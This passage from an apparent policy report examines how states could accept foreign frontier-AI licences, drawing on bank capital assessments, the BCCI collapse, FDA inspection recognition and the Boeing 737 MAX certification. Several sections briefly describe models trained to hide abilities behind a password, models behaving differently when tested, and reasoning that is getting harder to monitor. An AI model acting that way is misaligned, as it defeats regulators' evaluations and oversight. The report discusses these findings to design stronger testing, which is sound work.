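The EU had a slightly larger share of fully compliant components than the US but received the lower overall grade. The EU's one "non-compliant" component stemmed from a rule exempting European banks from holding capital against the risk that certain derivatives lose value when the other party's credit weakens, according to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014). The two weak American components concerned securitisation and the standard method for market risk, according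 to the Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* (2014).

The grades describe the rules that a jurisdiction has adopted. They do not cover how its supervisors work, and the assessors need not verify that banks follow the rules. The Committee leaves the quality of supervision to separate reviews by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014) reports that all the other jurisdictions the Committee had reviewed by then were "compliant". China was among them, so its written rules had earned a better grade than the American ones, but the grades did not show which country's supervisors were more likely to notice a failing bank. Switzerland was also among them. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities had to arrange the rescue of Credit Suisse, although the bank still met its capital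 requirements. The Swiss grade was ten years old by then, but a newer grade would not have assessed supervision either.

The 2014 grades for the EU and the US are still current for risk-based capital. The Basel Committee has scheduled new reports on both for the second quarter of 2027, covering the leverage ratio (a simpler limit on borrowing), and for the second quarter of 2029, covering the revised rules on risk-weighted assets. More recent grades cover other standards. The US was graded "largely compliant" on stable funding and large exposures in 2023, riskcompliance.biz reported, and the Basel Committee gave the UK the same grade on both in December 2025. South Korea received the top grade on the leverage ratio in October 2026, ahead of the UK and Canada, as 이 (2026) reported in *은행 과도한 빚 막는 한국의 자본규제가 국제 평가서 최고 등급 받았다*. South Korea's regulator had amended its detailed rules during the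 assessment.

The Korean case is typical. Assessors count any change a member jurisdiction finalises before a cut-off date, which gives members a reason to fix their rules quickly. An AI regulator could fix a weak rule quickly too, but it could not recruit and train a team of testers in the last three months of an assessment.

Banks have complained that the method is too mechanical. An article in the ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by the American Bankers Association, objected that the US could be marked down for technical differences even if it required more capital overall. The handbook treats stricter rules as compliant, but assessors may not use them to offset a gap elsewhere. The banks' objection is reasonable for capital, since extra capital can absorb a loss from any source. It would be a poor argument for AI licences, because very strict tests of hacking ability do not make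 up for a missing test on biological weapons.

### Home supervision after the collapse of BCCI

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed how a company can hide fraud when many regulators each supervise only part of it. Its holding company and one of its two main banks were registered in Luxembourg, the other main bank was registered in the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran it largely from London. It had offices in about 70 countries. Until 1987 the two banks had different auditors, so BCCI could move bad loans to wherever no one was checking. It also secretly controlled a large bank in Washington. When regulators in several countries closed BCCI in July 1991, they found fraud on an enormous scale.

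Luxembourg had a banking law and a competent authority, but almost all of BCCI's business lay outside the country, and the authority could not see the group as a whole. Host countries had accepted a home supervisor whose responsibility for the bank was mainly formal.

Congress responded in December 1991 with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act. Before a foreign bank can open a US branch, the Federal Reserve Board must normally find that the bank's home-country authorities supervise it comprehensively "on a consolidated basis", meaning they oversee the entire group worldwide. In 1992 the Basel Committee adopted a similar minimum standard and agreed that a host country may restrict or prohibit a bank's offices if the home supervisor does not meet it.

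Under its regulations, the Board considers whether the home supervisor makes sure that the bank can monitor and control its activities everywhere, and whether the supervisor receives regular examination or audit reports on foreign offices. It also considers whether the supervisor has information on dealings between the bank and its affiliates, obtains worldwide financial accounts, and evaluates capital and risk for the whole group. No single factor is decisive. The bank supplies the evidence with its application, and the Board's staff can question the home supervisor. Under a 1996 amendment, the Board has 180 days to decide and can extend the deadline once by another 180 days.

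The Board assesses each bank individually, although an earlier finding about another bank from the same country makes the next application easier. The 1996 amendment also lets the Board approve a bank whose home authorities are still actively working towards consolidated supervision, if the rest of the application supports approval. The Board used this power in 2008 to let the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China open a branch in New York. It did not find that the bank met the full test until May 2012.

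This procedure examines supervision more directly than the Basel grades do, because the Board considers what information reaches the home supervisor. But the Board still relies heavily on descriptions by the bank and its supervisor, and does not normally watch foreign examiners at work. A supervisor can also receive every report and overlook what is in it.

For frontier AI, the equivalent danger is that the home regulator sees only part of a developer's operations. A company might have its legal seat in one country, train its models in a second and keep its safety team in a third. If the home regulator licenses only public releases, it may also not know about a more capable model the company uses internally. An accepting state could adapt the Board's list by asking whether the home regulator learns of every large training run, wherever it takes place, and can demand test results from foreign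 subsidiaries.

### Watching drug inspectors at work

American and European regulators both inspect medicine factories to check whether production is clean, controlled and properly documented, and for years they often visited the same factories. Their 1998 agreement gave them three years to establish that their inspection systems were equivalent, but the period ended without general recognition.

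A 2012 American law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rely on foreign inspectorates it found capable of conducting inspections that met American requirements. This allowed the agency to accept different working methods if the results were good enough. The FDA still had to examine the inspectorates of all 28 member states then in the EU, whereas the EU had to examine only the FDA, which it found capable in mid-2017.

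The FDA built on audits that European inspectorates already carried out on one another under a joint programme. From 2014 it sent observers to these audits. The observers could see how auditors from other member states questioned an inspectorate and how its inspectors worked in a factory. The FDA also reviewed each country's laws, conflict-of-interest rules, training records, internal procedures and past inspection reports. The inspection reports were particularly useful because an experienced inspector can often tell from a colleague's report what the colleague failed to check.

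The FDA had found eight inspectorates capable by November 2017, when recognition began, and added others as it finished assessing them. It recognised the last one, Slovakia's, in July 2019. Germany, where many separate state authorities carry out inspections, was recognised only shortly before that. The work took about five years from the first observed audits to the last decision.

The approach suits AI because the examiners looked at finished work and at inspectors doing their jobs. It also recognized each country separately, so Spain did not have to wait for Slovakia. But each country's result was a simple yes, so outsiders cannot tell how close any inspectorate came to failing. The FDA also had advantages that an examiner of AI regulators would lack. Factory inspection is an old profession with settled standards, its inspectorates have thousands of past cases, and a good inspection method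 remains good for years.

### What an examiner of an AI regulator would need

Nobody has yet examined an AI regulator to decide whether to accept its licences. An examination modelled on the drug inspections would begin with complete licensing files. The examiner, not the home regulator, should choose the files and include a difficult case and a routine one. Each file should show what the developer submitted, what the regulator tested for itself, which doubts its staff raised and how it resolved them. A file in which every conclusion repeats the developer's report would be a bad sign, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

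Examiners would then watch a test or repeat one. They could also adapt a check used on medical laboratories, which regularly receive samples whose contents the sender knows. Researchers have trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and an examiner could give the foreign regulator such a model to see whether the regulator's testers find the ability. This would measure skill more directly than training certificates do, though testers who find an artificially hidden ability could still miss a real one.

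The examination should cover the regulator's computing capacity, because a regulator that can run only a few tests may miss rare successes. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1 per cent of attempts. Testers who try ten times have just under a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.99^10). With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95 per cent. A regulator with a small budget can therefore follow the same written procedure as a rich one and honestly report that the model failed. The examiner should ask how many attempts the regulator can afford on a long task, and whether it pays for them itself or depends on the developer's goodwill.

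The experience of a regulator's staff reveals more about its competence than their number does. Examiners would want to know whether the regulator employs people who have found serious problems in models before, and whether it could replace them if a developer hired three of them in the same month. They would also want to know who can overrule the testers, and whether that person has to record the decision in writing.

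A record of refusals is the most obvious evidence of a regulator's independence, but for years that record will contain few decisions. A regulator that refuses a quarter of applications on average would still approve ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time, assuming that the cases are statistically independent. Ten approvals in a row therefore cannot firmly rule out a regulator that strict, nor can they distinguish a lenient regulator from one that received good applications. Developers may also withdraw weak applications before the regulator rejects them. The examiner should therefore look for withdrawn applications, delayed launches, added conditions and cases in which the developer changed the model after a test.

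The World Internet Conference's review of 24 countries offers a rudimentary checklist. Its indicators separate legal powers from their use, so one covers whether the law provides for suspending or withdrawing a system and another covers whether the authorities have suspended or restricted one. The checklist also includes whether test results on specific models have been published. The review relies on public information, so it would miss good work that a regulator keeps confidential.

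Of the 24 countries studied, fewer than 40 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits, and only 5 had them for controls on deployment. A country without experienced testers would struggle to judge another country's, so many countries may be unable to carry out such examinations alone. Several accepting states could instead send a joint team, as the Basel Committee does, and each make its own decision using the team's report. The home regulator would also host fewer visits, which take its best staff away from testing. An overall rating for each country, like those issued by American aviation authorities, would be simpler to use but would not show whether the regulator was strong on hacking and weak on biology.

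### Joint testing by the AI institutes

So far, the closest thing to an examination of a foreign AI regulator's competence is the joint work of government AI institutes. Ten of them, including those of the US, the UK, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, launched an international network in San Francisco in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

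In the network's first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, faithfulness to a given text, and performance in several languages. A second exercise compared two models' safeguards in ten languages, using thousands of translated prompts. In the third, in 2025, institutes tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

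These exercises were meant to improve methods. The institutes learned how much results depend on seemingly small choices, such as the wording of a prompt, the number of attempts allowed and whether a person or another model does the scoring. If two institutes get different results from the same model, they can search for the choice that explains the difference. An accepting state can learn from that search how careful each institute is.

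But the exercises do little to test competence in licensing. The institutes agreed on the tasks beforehand and had no launch date to meet, and no developer stood to lose money if a model did badly. The British institute has come closer to real conditions in joint tests of unreleased models, and Thurnherr and colleagues mention American, Japanese and Singaporean partners in this kind of work. Even in those tests, the institutes advised the developer and did not decide whether the model could go on sale.

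Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that the British institute and the AI Office agree on who evaluates which systems, meet regularly to discuss what results mean, and eventually recognise each other's results. Where the methods are uncertain, they suggest that both bodies interpret the same evidence separately, because a disagreement would be informative. The World Internet Conference also puts methods and joint evaluations before mutual recognition of results. This order seems sensible, since regulators who have never tested anything together have little basis for trusting each other's results.

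### Evaluation reports that can cross borders

Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers tried, so even a competent regulator's report is of limited use abroad if it leaves out how they worked. Several proposals would set a minimum content for such reports. The World Internet Conference wants evaluators to describe the test conditions, scope and limitations, disclose possible conflicts of interest, and distinguish the model's own dangerous abilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The accompanying records would cover the developer's commitments, the body that assessed them, the measures taken against each risk and the date of the next review. A major new version would prompt another review. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is more detailed on chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, reports should include enough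 information about the questions, the help given to the model and the human comparison group for an outsider to judge the result.

Reporting abilities and safeguards separately is especially useful to an accepting state that wants to rely on the findings about ability and test only the safeguards itself. If the report contained only a combined verdict of "low risk", that state would have to repeat both sets of tests.

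A regulator's test report needs to state the exact version of the model, the number of attempts, the tools available and the computing budget. It should also list tests that failed for technical reasons, because a broken tool and an incapable model can produce the same score. A standard form would make omissions easier to spot, but it cannot prevent a regulator from filling in every field after a superficial test, so accepting states would still need to repeat a random selection of tests.

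### Evidence that the home regulator cannot share

A foreign examiner may be barred from reading the most important files. A report on how a model helps with a nerve agent itself contains dangerous information. Results on cyberattacks can reveal what an intelligence service knows about weaknesses in other countries' systems. Developers do not want rivals to learn how they train their models or which attacks defeat their safeguards.

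In August 2017 the FDA, the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency signed a commitment that allowed the FDA to share full drug inspection reports, including trade secrets, with its European partners. An AI agreement could contain a similar clause. But developers voluntarily grant the British institute much of its access, and they might grant less if its findings went straight to a foreign authority that could fine them.

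Classified evidence makes this examination harder. Thurnherr and colleagues advise the British institute and the AI Office to keep evaluations separate where they require highly sensitive information or deep access to a model. That is prudent, but a licence would often depend on those evaluations. If governments followed the advice strictly, they would recognise each other's results mainly on the evaluations that matter least to licensing.

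Close allies could let a few examiners with security clearance read the files on site and report only whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Other countries could send their own test questions to the home regulator and receive the scores. The home regulator would then know the questions, and the accepting state would have to trust it to run the test properly, but could include some questions with a known result as a check. Any other state would receive only a summary without the underlying evidence and would have to take the conclusion on trust. It may have good reasons to do so, but it should not record the result as one it has examined.

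### Tests that do not show how a model behaves in use

A skilled, independent regulator that shares its files can still misjudge a model, because tests have limits. Unlike factory equipment, a model can respond to signs that it is being tested, and later behave differently with real users, other tools or much longer tasks.

Testers have partly relied on the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer or act. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that this evidence is weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Other methods cannot yet fully replace this evidence. An uneventful test, especially one that depends on reading the model's reasoning, therefore supports a weaker conclusion than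 it seemed to a year or two ago, although the findings do not mean that models routinely deceive their testers.

If two regulators use the same method and a model conceals the same behaviour from both, their agreement adds confidence but hardly any information. Accepting states therefore have some reason to value a home regulator whose methods differ from their own, even though this makes its reports harder to compare.

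Tests give stronger evidence of what a model can do than of what it will do. Testers who get a model to break into a network have shown that it has the ability, but good behavior in 500 simulated offices does not show that the model will behave well elsewhere. An accepting state could reasonably rely on a foreign finding that a model is dangerous, yet ask for more evidence before relying on a finding that it is safe.

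The home regulator's record after AI systems are released can supply some of what is missing. An examiner could compare the predictions in older licensing files with the incidents that followed. A regulator that missed a problem before release but noticed it quickly afterwards, warned others and changed its tests may deserve more trust than one with no reported incidents, which may not be looking for them. Few countries could provide such a record now. The World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in only 6 of the 24 countries it covered.

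## What the accepting state still checks itself

A regulator that relies on a foreign approval usually checks a few questions itself and leaves the rest to the home regulator, so it needs a rule for choosing which questions to check. Aviation authorities have written such rules in more detail than anyone else, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how those rules can fail.

### What aviation treaties settle

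Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires states to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that an aircraft's country of registration has issued or validated. This duty applies only if that country's requirements for them at least match the international minimum standards, according to the text in South Africa's *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, a working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization.

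A certificate of airworthiness covers a single aircraft. Article 33 lets an American airliner land in Paris without a French review of its design. But if a French airline buys the same model and registers it in France, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must first approve the design. The Convention does not oblige EASA to accept the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) type certificate, which approves the design.

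An agreement between the EU and the United States, in force since May 2011, covers design approvals. Its working rules are the Technical Implementation Procedures. According to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page, the current version is Revision 7, which took effect in November 2023, and an amendment to it took effect on 10 June 2025. In the amendment, the FAA and EASA mainly simplified the paperwork for parts and some small used aircraft.

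Under the FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures For Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, each authority gives the other's certifications the same validity as its own but keeps its own requirements. An American aircraft has to meet EASA's requirements before EASA approves it, though in most areas the FAA checks that it does. If the two authorities disagree about what a rule means, the one that wrote it decides.

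### A new aircraft

An American manufacturer with a new airliner design applies to the FAA for a type certificate, and can ask for European approval at the same time or later. The FAA sends EASA the application with a description of all novel features, any exemptions and special conditions, and how the manufacturer will show that the aircraft meets the rules.

A new airliner always counts as "Non-Basic", so EASA may conduct a technical validation. Only new piston engines and propellers normally avoid this. EASA's specialists first learn about the design in meetings with the manufacturer and the FAA, and usually fly the aircraft. They are not allowed to use these flights to repeat the FAA's tests.

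EASA then writes a work plan listing what it will examine. Each item must fall under criteria both authorities have agreed on, such as new technology or a new special condition. An item can also come from EASA's public list of "safety emphasis items", subjects it wants to examine on every aircraft of a certain class. EASA's specialists must justify any request to read a test report, and their managers must approve it. If the plan goes beyond the criteria, the FAA is supposed to object. For everything outside the plan, the FAA decides on EASA's behalf whether the aircraft meets European requirements. The FAA then sends EASA a statement that the aircraft complies, and EASA issues its own certificate. The same procedure applies in reverse when Airbus wants American approval.

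The two authorities want these second reviews to shrink. They record how many working hours and flight-test hours each validation takes, how long the applicant waits and how many new issue papers the second authority writes. A joint board reviews these figures every year. The figures do not include how many safety faults the second review found, so the board can see how much work and delay validation involves more easily than what it achieves.

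### A design change

Manufacturers change their aircraft for decades after the first approval, and most of the changes never reach the second authority. The table shows how EASA handles a change that the FAA has approved.

| Change | EASA's part | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, or major but "Basic" with no effect on the certificate | Accepts it without an application or review | None needed |
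| Basic, but requires a new or revised certificate | Checks that the application is complete and issues the certificate | 15 working days |
| Non-Basic | May examine the points that made the change Non-Basic | 30 working days to ask for missing information, but none for the decision |

A major change is Non-Basic if it meets any of ten criteria. The criteria include new technology, a novel use of existing technology, a new method of showing compliance, an appreciable effect on pilot training and a link to a safety emphasis item. Technology counts as new if the accepting authority as a whole has not dealt with it before, even if the home authority knows it well.

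The manufacturer proposes the classification and the home authority confirms it. The accepting authority must use that classification even if it has doubts. It can mark the case for a later audit, and it also audits a sample of the approvals it accepted without review. But it should not use an audit to question an approval it has already given, unless it discovers an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules. The classification can therefore determine whether European engineers review a system at all. When Boeing sent the FAA a description of a revised flight control system for the 737 in December 2019, the covering letter, *Re-Submittal of Deliverable 2, Certification Plan 23168* (Pasztor, 2019), included the line "EASA Level: Non-Basic".

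This division of work saves considerable effort, but the accepting authority relies on the manufacturer and the home authority to tell it what is new. If they overlook something new or describe it badly, the accepting authority will probably miss it too.

### How the 737 MAX passed two reviews

In June 2012, Boeing applied to have the 737 MAX approved as a new version of the existing 737. Its larger engines altered its handling in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft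 crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The FAA lets employees of large manufacturers carry out certification work on its behalf. After the 737 MAX crashes, it asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the plane's flight controls. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA at first let Boeing's certification unit accept about 40 per cent of the project's certification plans, and delegated more as the project went on. The FAA initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those too. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions for the FAA.

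The reviewers thought even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed involved and oversaw the work properly. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. Boeing had scattered the description of the software over several documents, and did not update some of them when it extended MCAS from high-speed manoeuvres to low-speed flight, where the software acted much more aggressively. The draft pilots' manual lost its description of MCAS during certification, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the system either. The reviewers thought Boeing should have presented MCAS as new, because it differed in important ways from an earlier version on a military tanker. They believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

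EASA reviewed the same aircraft and approved it in March 2017, the same month as the FAA. Its team examined the engines, the electronically controlled spoilers, the cockpit displays and the handling of unreliable airspeed readings. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) states that MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to the agency as either novel or critical. The European team had concentrated on the new features that others pointed out to it, so it missed the importance of MCAS, as the FAA had.

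EASA made at least one useful request at the time. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, it recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of how single and multiple failures affect the whole aircraft. Boeing kept that analysis as an internal document. Nobody can say whether European engineers would have found the fault in it, but they did not receive it because EASA had no power to require it.

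In September 2017, before the first 737 MAX crash, EASA and the FAA further expanded automatic acceptance of foreign approvals by signing Revision 6 of their procedures. The revision extended acceptance to all repair designs and removed the last restrictions on accepting approvals of standard equipment, as Aviation Today's *EASA, FAA Sign Reach Milestone in Validation Improvement Road Map* (2017) reported. EASA had validated the 737 MAX under Revision 5, so these changes cannot explain the failure.

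### The groundings of March 2019

After the Lion Air crash, other countries still followed the FAA. On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual telling pilots what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself, and EASA endorsed the order the same day.

The second crash, on 10 March 2019, ended this deference. China's aviation authority told airlines to stop flying the aircraft on 11 March. The same day, the FAA told foreign authorities that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS, but let the aircraft keep flying. EASA suspended flights on 12 March, citing technical evidence that the two accidents had similar causes. Canada followed on 13 March, and the FAA, which knew the aircraft best, issued its own order later that day.

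EASA's order also covered foreign airlines flying into, within or out of the EU. For a day, an American airline could have had a valid certificate for a 737 MAX but no permission to land it in Europe. Accepting states could act quickly because they had kept the power to stop an aircraft without first persuading the home regulator. An AI regulator would need the same power over a foreign model, including one that local users access on servers abroad.

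### Europe's own conditions

On 1 April 2019 EASA told the FAA that it would approve the modifications itself and review the flight controls and related systems more widely. EASA assigned about 20 experts to the task for about 20 months (EASA, 2020). If all of them had worked on it full-time, that would be about 33 person-years of work for changes to a single aircraft family.

The wider review found problems beyond MCAS. A fault in one bundle of wires could have moved the stabiliser without a command, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. Simulator sessions with EASA's pilots showed that the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed demanded too much of the crew. Some simulated failures also did not match the predictions in Boeing's documents.

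The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), published in November, set conditions for the aircraft's return, including new flight control and display software and revised crew procedures. EASA cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, after the United States, Canada and Brazil. It required the same physical and software changes as the FAA, so American and European airlines fly the same aircraft, but it added some conditions of its own. It lets pilots disable the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, if it goes off by mistake. EASA also temporarily banned certain high-precision approaches because Boeing had not tested them suitably with failed sensors and EASA's own simulations did not fully support them. For one autopilot limit, it assumed that pilots take one second, not half a second, to notice a fault. EASA's *Boeing 737-8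 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021) extended the agency's return-to-service rules to foreign airlines that hold EASA authorisation.

AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reported that EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agency had carried out its own flight tests and had not relied on others to do so. The one exception was a type of failure for which EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests, because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

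### European validation since the crashes

Ky also told the European Parliament that EASA's involvement in American projects had steadily declined under the 2011 agreement, and that the agency would now act more independently. EASA had already done so when it allowed the existing aircraft to fly but made its approval of the next large version, the 737-10, conditional on several further improvements. Boeing had to make the aircraft less dependent on any one sensor, update several safety analyses and improve its methods for producing them. It also had to fit the sensor improvement to aircraft already in service.

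In 2026, the US FAA certified first the smaller 737-7 (*FAA vor Zulassung der Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026) and then, on 20 October, the 737-10. It had paused in late September to examine a newly disclosed software fault (*Die 737-MAX-Familie ist komplett*, 2026). The 737-10 has the improved sensor system, which will become standard across the 737 MAX family (Thome, 2026, *U.S. FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, largest member of 737 MAX family*). Its approval also triggers new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

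Europe and Canada did not approve the 737-10 at the same time as the United States. Ostrower reported in *Boeing aiming for Canadian and European certification for 737-10 in "months"* that Boeing was aiming for both certificates within months. The conditions EASA attached to the 737-10 are better evidence than the gap that the agency has become stricter. The gap alone does not prove it, because the 737-9 also waited eight months for European approval in 2018, before either crash.

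The written procedures have changed less than EASA's attitude. Revision 7, which came four years after the groundings, still requires the accepting authority to follow the home authority's classification. EASA's greater independence therefore depends on how it uses technical validation, and on the FAA and Boeing telling it what is new. Closer checks also take longer, and the delays can become a political issue, as they did in the 2026 dispute between the United States and Canada over aircraft approvals.

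### What a second check is worth

Some invented numbers illustrate how much a second check can add. Suppose developers submit 1,000 AI models, of which 100 are unsafe. The home regulator stops 90 of the unsafe models and wrongly refuses 45 of the 900 safe ones. It licenses the remaining 865, of which 10 (1.2 per cent) are unsafe. The accepting state then applies a different test, which catches 6 of the 10 unsafe models and passes all the safe ones. This leaves 4 unsafe models among 859, or 0.5 per cent. If the accepting state repeats the home regulator's test instead, it may catch none of the 10, leaving the share at 1.2 per cent.

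The 60 per cent figure applies only to models that have already passed one review. A test could catch 90 per cent of all unsafe models and still miss these ten if it fails on the same kinds of model as the home regulator's test. EASA's original review of the 737 MAX was thorough in many areas, but its review of MCAS nearly repeated the American one.

It is also generous to assume that the second test passes every safe model. The home regulator wrongly refused 5 per cent of the safe ones. If the accepting state did the same, it would refuse about 43 safe models to stop 6 unsafe ones, so nearly nine out of ten refusals would be mistakes, compared with one in three for the home regulator. The share would be higher, even though both tests are equally good at recognising safe models, because few unsafe ones are left by the time the second regulator starts. The accepting state should therefore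 investigate further after a bad result instead of automatically refusing the model.

The accepting state can save work by reviewing only models with novel features. Suppose 200 of the 865 licensed models have such features, including 8 of the 10 unsafe ones. Reviewing only those 200 would catch about 5 unsafe models instead of 6, with less than a quarter of the work. The saving disappears if the developer and the home regulator fail to label the novel models correctly, as happened with MCAS. An accepting state could guard against this by also examining a few models, and a few features of each, that nobody has described as new.

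### Which model updates need a new review

Developers change AI models far more often than Boeing changes aircraft, so most decisions under a recognition agreement would concern updates. Some rules already address when a changed model counts as new. California requires a public report on a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

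Neither rule determines when a foreign licence needs another review, and computation would be a poor guide for that purpose. Researchers have removed models' safeguards with very little additional training. An accepting state should ask instead whether an update changes what the model can do, what prevents misuse or who can use it. A scheme modelled on the aviation procedures might look like this:

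| Update | What the accepting state would do |
|---|---|
| New layout or billing system, with the same model, safeguards and tools | Accept it without notice |
| Urgent repair of a safeguard that attackers have learned to bypass | Accept it at once and check a sample afterwards |
| Compressed version of the model that runs more cheaply | Confirm within days that the home regulator repeated the agreed tests and got similar results |
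| Further training that may add abilities, new tools, weaker safeguards or release of the model for download | Review the affected points itself before release |

Tools deserve particular attention because they can make an unchanged model more dangerous. If a regulator licensed a model that reads web pages, and the developer later lets it fill in forms, make payments and run programs for hours without supervision, the regulator can learn little from the earlier tests about what the model might now do. MCAS became dangerous in a similar way, when Boeing extended an existing function to new conditions without fully updating the older safety documents.

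Small updates can also add up. Suppose a new review is required only if an update raises a model's success rate on a dangerous task by more than 5 percentage points. A developer could raise the rate by 24 points through twelve monthly updates of 2 points each without triggering a review. The regulator should therefore compare each update with the last version it fully tested, not with the previous month's. The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticised a comparable weakness in the rules for modified aircraft. It found that the FAA had followed the rules, which worked for separate changes but did not adequately address the cumulative effect of many changes or how new systems interact with old ones.

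As in aviation, the developer could propose the class of an update and the home regulator could confirm it. But the accepting state should see the full list of changes, including those the developer and home regulator consider minor, and should be able to reclassify any of them before release. The aviation procedures do not allow this. This review would delay updates, and a period of 15 working days would be difficult for a company that updates its model every two weeks. A regulator could limit the delay by allowing only two or three days for an objection and letting urgent security fixes go ahead immediately.

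The accepting state could also approve a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration allows this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer describes the changes it plans and how it will test them, and needs no new application for changes that stay within the approved plan. A frontier developer could similarly get permission to retrain a model on recent news, as long as agreed tests show no increase in dangerous abilities. This would work less well for large training runs, because developers often cannot predict which abilities will emerge.

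### Checks that depend on the country

The accepting state gains most from running its own tests when the results depend on its language, law or infrastructure. The home regulator has little reason to run these tests, so the accepting state is also unlikely to repeat that regulator's mistakes.

Safeguards that work in English can fail in a language that was rare in the model's training data. In their joint exercise, the government AI institutes tested safeguards in ten languages, but the EU alone has 24 official languages. Besides translating the home regulator's questions, local testers would try slang, dialects and mixtures of two languages, as users do.

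Legal differences affect both what a model should do and which safeguards are available. If a licence relies on identity checks, the accepting state would have to find out whether they work with local documents. It might also have its own rules on election advertising, medical advice or services for children. Breaking these rules can make a product unlawful, but it does not necessarily mean that the model is dangerous, so a regulator should decide legality and safety separately. Otherwise it could repeat a whole safety review because of a missing age check.

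Differences in infrastructure matter most for cyberattacks. The home regulator may have tested a model against the industrial equipment common in its own country, while water companies in the accepting state use different controllers or older software. The accepting state may not want to tell a foreign regulator which weaknesses worry it, so it has good reason to test the model against its own equipment itself.

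The aviation procedures suggest how to keep such a list from growing without limit. Each authority publishes its safety emphasis items, and both are supposed to shorten their lists over time. If the FAA has learned to apply a special European requirement correctly, EASA can move the item to a second part of its list, where the requirement remains in force but the FAA checks it without a European review. A Korean regulator could similarly run its own Korean-language tests on the first few American models, then let the American testers take over once their results matched its own.

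### What the licence should cover

Both regulators need to know exactly which product they are discussing. An aircraft's type certificate comes with a data sheet that identifies the approved models and their limits. An AI licence that named only "Model X" would be too vague, because the same name can cover several versions, and the product people use also includes the filters, instructions and tools around the model.

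The licence should first identify the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A developer can compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of those numbers. A compressed version of the model would have a different hash even if it gave nearly the same answers, so the licence should list the permitted variants and the tests each must pass. Many services send easy questions to a small model and difficult ones to a large one, so their licences have to cover both models.

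It should then list the safeguards, including the version and settings of any filter that blocks dangerous requests, and the developer's standing instructions to the model. A filter that blocks a request at 50 per cent suspicion protects better than the same filter set to 90 per cent. The list of tools should state what the model may do with each one, such as whether it can delete a company's files or only read them. The licence should also state the conditions of use, such as how long the model may work without supervision, how many copies may work together, which languages the regulator tested and whether users can download the weights. A licence for a service on the developer's own servers should not cover downloaded copies, because users could remove the safeguards from them.

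A foreign regulator can easily check the hash of a model that anyone can download. For an online service, it sees only the answers, which can vary even when the model hasn't changed. It could send a fixed set of questions at random times and look for unusual shifts, but it might miss small changes, and a developer could recognise the questions. To get stronger evidence, it would need the home regulator to inspect the developer's servers and deployment records and share the result. The accepting state could make this a condition of recognition, and treat any version the licence doesn't cover as unlicensed until one of the two regulators has examined it.

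## How recognition changes the strictness of licensing

Once other countries accept its licences, a home state may license more loosely, because its developers can sell abroad without facing a second regulator and many of the people a dangerous model could harm live elsewhere. It may instead license more strictly if the accepting states demand a minimum standard and its developers would lose sales without recognition. Economists have studied both incentives for ordinary products, and there are real cases in banking and data protection.

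### What economic theory predicts

*A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards* (Costinot, 2008) compares two rules. Under national treatment, the main principle of the World Trade Organization, each government sets the standard for everything sold in its market and must treat foreign and domestic products alike. Under mutual recognition, which the EU uses, each government sets the standard for its own firms, and the other countries must admit their products.

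The model has two identical countries with one firm each, and both firms sell in both countries. A firm can make a cheap version of its product that harms the public or a cleaner version that costs more. Buyers ignore the harm because one purchase hardly changes it, so the firms make the cleaner version only if a government requires it. Each government cares about its own residents and its own firm's profits, and product standards are its only tool. The harm stays in the country where people use the product.

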